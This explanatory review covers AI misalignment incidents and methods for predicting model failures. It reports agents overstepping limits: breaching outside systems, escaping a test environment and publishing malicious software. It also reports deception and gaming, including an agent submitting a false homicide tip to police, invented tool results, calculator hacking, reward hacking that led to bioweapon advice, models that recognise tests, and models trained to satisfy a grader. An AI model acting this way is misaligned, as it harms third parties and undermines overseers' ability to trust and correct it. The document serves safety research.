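Giving a model permission may also hide misbehavior instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues re-examined models trained on insecure code that was requested for a legitimate purpose, which had looked safe in 2025. GPT-4.1 still gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question resembled the training examples and included a note that it was for a class. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to either kind of question. The same was true of GPT-4o trained on the insecure code, so the effect depends on the model.

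When a fifth of GPT-4o's training examples were insecure code and the rest were good examples, less than 0.4% of its answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code. A developer who tested the model only with ordinary questions would see little sign of the misalignment.

These experiments used fixed examples rather than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to reinforcement learning by training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself. The model then misbehaved only when it saw the exact permission used in its training, and did so in 11.6% of answers. After training on another model's answers, the rate was 21.6%. The hidden problem is probably smaller in real training, but it may not disappear.

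### Agents that broke rules on real websites

In 2026, AI companies began to report agents breaking rules outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on someone else's server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a fee or an access code, or got around the limits of one of its own tools. Some of the cases involved websites belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects to be minimal.

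Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a police form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The model submitted a tip saying it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the tip went to spam and nobody investigated it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

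More serious cases had emerged over the summer. OpenAI said in July that its agents had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then found that Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes a previously undisclosed case in which OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki about coding. OpenAI said the case was similar to ones it had already disclosed. Fortune (2026) reports that independent researchers have since found more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI posted messages and shared data with each other.

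### Persistence, bad goals or unclear instructions

A person who invented a witness statement in a murder case would show very bad character. When Claude did so, there was at least one more innocent explanation, which is that its instructions were unclear. They banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but as Bot Mutiny notes, they did not rule out submitting forms. The model was asked to perform an example task, and the page had a form. This doesn't excuse the invented sighting, but clearer instructions would probably have prevented it.

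The companies' mistakes also contributed to the summer incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left Anthropic's test environment connected to the internet. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access and did not say which systems it could attack. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* adds that both companies had given agents problems that were too hard or impossible, which encouraged the agents to cheat.

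Anthropic tested how much the instructions mattered by restarting its models partway through the incidents and changing the evidence they saw. In a September assessment, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack. Unclear instructions were a large part of the problem for that model. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on when given clearer evidence that its target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better instructions might have helped, but they would not have removed Mythos 5's readiness to risk harm to finish the exercise.

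Anthropic calls this recklessness. It also found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks, coordinated with other agents or tried to avoid oversight. This is weaker evidence than a confession would be, because a model with hidden goals might not reveal them. But most of what Anthropic found fits over-persistence better than malice, and is quite unlike the villainous characters that appeared in the emergent misalignment experiments.

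A model that has taken on a villain's character might give a user dangerous advice about anything, while an over-persistent one would be most dangerous on long, difficult tasks with a clear measure of success. Over-persistence can still be very harmful. Mythos 5 published malicious software to complete a test, and 15 outside systems installed it.

### Whether cheating or small incidents predict serious harm

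The best evidence for a link between cheating in training and serious harm is an experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company trained a large model on 80 of its real training environments that it knew a model could hack. In simulations based partly on the summer incidents, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the security simulations.

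Since the earlier version serves as a control, this is good evidence that a large amount of reward hacking can cause dangerous behavior. It doesn't show how much hacking it takes. Anthropic's ordinary training also contains some hacking. In February the company discarded three days of training on one model after noticing signs of it, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for various faults. It suspects that hacking it failed to catch contributed to the summer incidents. But when it looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found no single cause, and this kind of reasoning had not become more common during the training runs it examined.

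Nobody has shown that small incidents in deployed AI systems predict serious ones. The catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores cases by how far agents exceeded their instructions and how much they hid, which could help researchers look for a pattern. In 25 cases an agent did both, and in five it took steps that might have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. But the catalogue doesn't show how many tasks agents completed without trouble, and many minor cases don't necessarily mean that a major one is coming, as with near-misses in factories.

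There are also too few serious incidents to support a comparison. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found four. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, with the same kind of mistake in the setup, so they mainly show where models had the opportunity to do harm. Other models might have done the same in those tests.

Anthropic had reported milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, which looks like a warning in hindsight, but it says its pre-release checks did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. When the company later measured the two behaviors directly, Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, did unusually badly. This suggests the behaviors might be useful warning signs, but the company chose what to measure after it knew what had gone wrong.

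A fairer test would record how often each new model commits small violations, and then give every model the same opportunity to do serious harm in a simulation. Anthropic has built simulations that could be used for the second step. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models caused harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not be a good estimate of how often they would harm a real system.

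## Task difficulty, and predictors built from AI systems' own results

A teacher who sees a student solve a hard algebra problem will usually assume the student can also do simple sums. People mostly learn the easy parts of a subject first, so success on a hard problem is a good sign of success on easier ones. Users reason the same way about language models, and after a few impressive answers they may stop checking routine work. If success on hard tasks doesn't predict success on easy ones for these models, users will miss errors in the work they no longer check.

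### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people use a language model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. Participants in an online survey estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw its answer to a different question and could change their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change it. They changed it more often after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

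The researchers trained a program on these responses to predict what a person would believe about a model after seeing one of its answers. They then simulated users of eight models, who relied on a model whenever they thought it was likely enough to be right. When a 50% chance was enough, GPT-4 matched users' expectations best, scoring 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When mistakes were so serious that users needed to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest at 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored highest at 0.392.

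A more capable model can do worse because people choose which tasks to give it. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. Users will soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic, but they may conclude that the second can do any mathematics and rely on it for basic calculus.

The reversal in the survey data is slight, though. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score mostly measures how doubtful people were about the questions a model got wrong. The scores imply that the simulated users gave both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions. All eight models were falsely reassuring, and GPT-4 was only marginally worse than the rest. The models are also long out of date, and people may judge chatbots differently after two more years of using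 them.

### Errors on easy questions

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared models' errors with how difficult people found the same questions. On average, questions that were easy for people were also easy for the models. But larger models with more training in following instructions still made mistakes at every level of difficulty, even the lowest.

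These models made the problem worse because they tended to give plausible wrong answers instead of avoiding the question, as Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, noted. A person who finds a task too hard often hesitates or says so, which gives others a second warning. Wout Schellaert, one of the study's researchers, told AlphaGalileo that asking users to catch the errors is not the solution, because people rely on models too much and can't recognize wrong results.

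Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a model that succeeds once may still fail the next time. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, running each three times. Several were flawless on one run and failed completely on another. By contrast, a person who marks one set of exam papers perfectly can nearly always mark the next. Most models were highly accurate when they finished the task, so accuracy did little to identify the usable ones.

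### Asking models what people find hard

Exam designers normally find out how hard a question is by trying it on hundreds of students. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could replace the students. They gave more than 20 models exam questions with the correct answers, asked how difficult each question would be for people, and compared the estimates with students' results.

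The models' difficulty rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with rankings based on the students' results, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.41 for SAT mathematics and 0.13 for the US medical licensing exam. More capable models were not reliably better. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, while the older GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44. The models agreed more with one another than with the students, so a consensus among several models would be misleading evidence that a question was easy for students.

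The models' own mistakes were an even worse guide to what people find hard. Many questions that students often got wrong were trivial for the models. Telling a model to act like a weak student didn't help much, because it usually still answered correctly. Its accuracy typically changed by less than one percentage point, according to The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand*. Averaging difficulty estimates across several such roles did raise GPT-5's correlation, but only to a modest 0.47.

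Models' difficulty ratings were also poor predictors of their own errors, barely better than chance. Users therefore can't rely on these ratings to decide which answers to check, and need a measure of difficulty based on what models actually get right and wrong.

### How ADeLe predicts success

ADeLe rates the difficulty of a task on 18 scales instead of one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in April 2026. Eleven scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding other people's beliefs, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the task is and how long it would take a competent person.

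1. **Rate the tasks.** A written guide describes each level of each scale from 0 to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. GPT-4o used the guide to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the levels that a group of five people agreed on.
2. **Measure the model.** The model answers all the questions. For each scale, the researchers keep only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other, and plot how often the model succeeds at each level. Its ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.
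3. **Predict new results.** A statistical program learns from that model's successes and failures. It takes a new question's 18 ratings, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and returns a probability of success.

The curve in the second step has this general form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (ability − demand)))

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. With a steepness of 1.5, a value invented for this example, it would succeed on 88% of questions at level 3, 50% at level 4.3 and 26% at level 5. Its average score on the natural science questions was 62%. If the test had contained many more of the hardest questions, that average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Unlike the results of a factor analysis, the ability score doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

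The researchers tested the predictions by pairing a question that a model got right with one that it got wrong, and checking whether the program had given the first a higher chance of success. It did so 84% of the time for questions like those it had learned from, 81% for new kinds of task and 75% for new benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%. The predicted probabilities differed from the real success rates by an average of about one percentage point on familiar material and four on new benchmarks.

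*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary for the public, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This is probably the 0.88 that the 2025 paper reports for GPT-4o on the pairwise test, for questions similar to the training ones. If so, it doesn't mean 88% of the predictions were correct. The paper's figure for GPT-4o on new tasks was 0.85.

ADeLe meets the standard that the questionnaires failed, because its creators checked its predictions against what models went on to do. But they predicted correct answers to benchmark questions, which are quite different from the hand-graded work that Epoch AI used, and even more different from harm. A new model must also take the whole test before anyone can make predictions for it, and the questions must be hard enough. OpenAI's o1, which is much weaker than today's models, answered 84% of them correctly. Predictions for reasoning models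 like o1 worsened most on new benchmarks, which the researchers attribute partly to a shortage of very difficult questions.

### Separating a model's ability from its size

A second approach infers abilities from benchmark scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns posted in February 2026, sets out two conditions for saying that benchmarks measure mathematical ability. Scores on different mathematics benchmarks should correlate with one another, and they should do so more strongly than they correlate with scores on, say, a geography quiz.

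The second condition is hard to meet because large models tend to do better at everything. In an earlier factor analysis of 591 models, a single general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. Kearns argues that such factors are largely proxies for a model's size, which is public for open models and has no equivalent in people.

Computer scientists instead predict benchmark scores from a model's size or training, or from a summary of its other scores, but their methods treat flaws in a benchmark as if they were real differences in ability. Kearns combined the two approaches. His structured capabilities model keeps the usual equation linking a score to a hidden trait, here an ability, and adds one for the ability itself. In simplified form, the added equation is:

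ability = effect of size + other differences between models

This lets size contribute to an ability without being mistaken for it. The error term in the usual equation allows for mislabeled answers and other faults in a benchmark. Kearns fitted the model to results from a public leaderboard. After accounting for the complexity of each statistical model, it described the scores better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the computer scientists' method.

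That is useful evidence that the abilities reflect more than model size. But the only outcome was again a benchmark score, so the abilities might not predict anything that matters to a user. The method also requires each model's size, which the developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish. The factors could also change with a new generation of models, because they describe how a whole collection of models varies.

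### Estimating rare failures from a small test

ADeLe and Kearns's model predict what an AI system can do. For safety, people also need to know how often it will do something harmful. A test of 1,000 questions may miss a failure that will occur many times among billions of conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near-failures to estimate how often such failures will occur.

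A model's answers vary, so a question that it refuses nearly every time may still produce a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues measure this probability for each test question and look at the ten questions with the highest values. They found that the highest probability usually grows in a regular way as the number of questions increases:

−ln p = K × n^(−c)

Here *p* is the failure probability of the riskiest question one would expect among *n* questions, ln is the natural logarithm, and *K* and *c* are constants estimated from the test.

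Suppose, with invented figures, that the riskiest of 100 questions has a failure probability *p* of 0.0001 and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 0.001. The values of −ln *p* are 9.21 and 6.91, so the tenfold increase in questions multiplies −ln *p* by 0.75. If the same ratio holds for two more tenfold increases, −ln *p* falls to about 3.89, and the riskiest of 100,000 questions has a failure probability of about 0.02, or one in 50. Someone who asked each of the 1,000 test questions once would most likely see no failures.

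The researchers tested the formula by generating up to 100,000 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information and using a small share of them to predict the risk among the rest. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. That is rough, but a developer could still use it to tell whether to expect a failure once a month or once a century. Across all their settings, the formula underestimated the risk about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

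Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses answers that give the same information in other ways. A smaller experiment that looked for a key term anywhere in the answer also gave fairly accurate forecasts. But the test questions and the later ones came from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and the researchers did not test whether the forecasts stay accurate when the questions change.

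### Replaying real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI forecasts a new model's misbehavior using messages from real users instead of invented questions. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from a previous model, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Another AI model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same grader examines the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

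This table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The forecasts used people's conversations with GPT-5.2. All figures are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
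| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning suggests is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast in the first row is impressive because it predicted nearly all of the increase in invented tool results, which GPT-5.4 produced three times as often as its predecessor. The largest error is in the last row, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for something. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21, mainly because the simulation did not match the real system closely enough. With a perfect match, the largest error for any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

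Across three releases, the forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, and even last year's figures would reflect that. A stricter test is to compare the forecasts with the assumption that rates stay the same from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Developers most need a warning when rates change substantially, and the simulation was more accurate in eight of the eleven categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

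OpenAI registered its first forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after release, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The final comparison uses the later forecasts, and the first ones did not significantly beat either the no-change assumption or a method based on OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

Of these methods, this is still the closest to how researchers validated human warning signs, because it makes a forecast first and then checks it against real use. But the outcome it forecasts is a reply that a grader judges undesirable, rather than an injury or a loss. The sample also leaves out business customers, conversations with attached files and programmers who use the models through other software. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.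 OpenAI considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks.

### Agents and outside auditors

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can act, because it may run a command that the earlier model never tried. Letting an unreleased model run that command on a live system could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the responses of files, programs and websites, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code and other records, a model asked to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

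Even a realistic response from a simulated tool doesn't show what the action would have done to the real system. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), which describes tests of customer-service agents, notes that its simulations replace any tool that makes changes with an imitation, so they don't test side effects. In the incidents that AI companies reported in 2026, the harm often consisted of side effects.

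Outsiders face a more basic problem, because they can't see the company's conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, which is good for conversations that old. But for the six kinds of misbehavior most connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. An outside auditor could use WildChat to check how a chatbot handles hateful requests but would learn little about an agent.

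### Whether developers could train toward the predictors

Developers could train models to score well on ADeLe because its questions come from public benchmarks. One of its scales rates how likely a question is to have appeared elsewhere, which helps to account for memorized answers but can't show whether a particular developer trained on the questions. Kearns's method would treat unusual success on one benchmark as error, but if a developer had trained on many benchmarks, the model would seem more able than it is.

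The formula for rare failures depends on the ten riskiest questions in the test. A developer who trained a model to refuse those ten would lower the forecast, even if thousands of similar questions still caused failures. Testers would need a new set of questions after each round of training.

Tests that replay real conversations are harder to prepare for, since users keep supplying new conversations. Models also have trouble recognizing them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it flagged at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones. This matters because models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some safety tests, as *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports.

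The weak point is the grader. If a company trained its models to satisfy the grader, the models could learn to misbehave in ways that it misses. Both the forecast and the observed rate after release would then fall, because the same grader produces both, and the two figures would agree even though users were still being misled. Some of the grades also depend on reading the model's written reasoning, which future models may leave out or disguise. A company could guard against this by having people read a random sample of replies that the grader had passed, and by comparing its figures with users' complaints.
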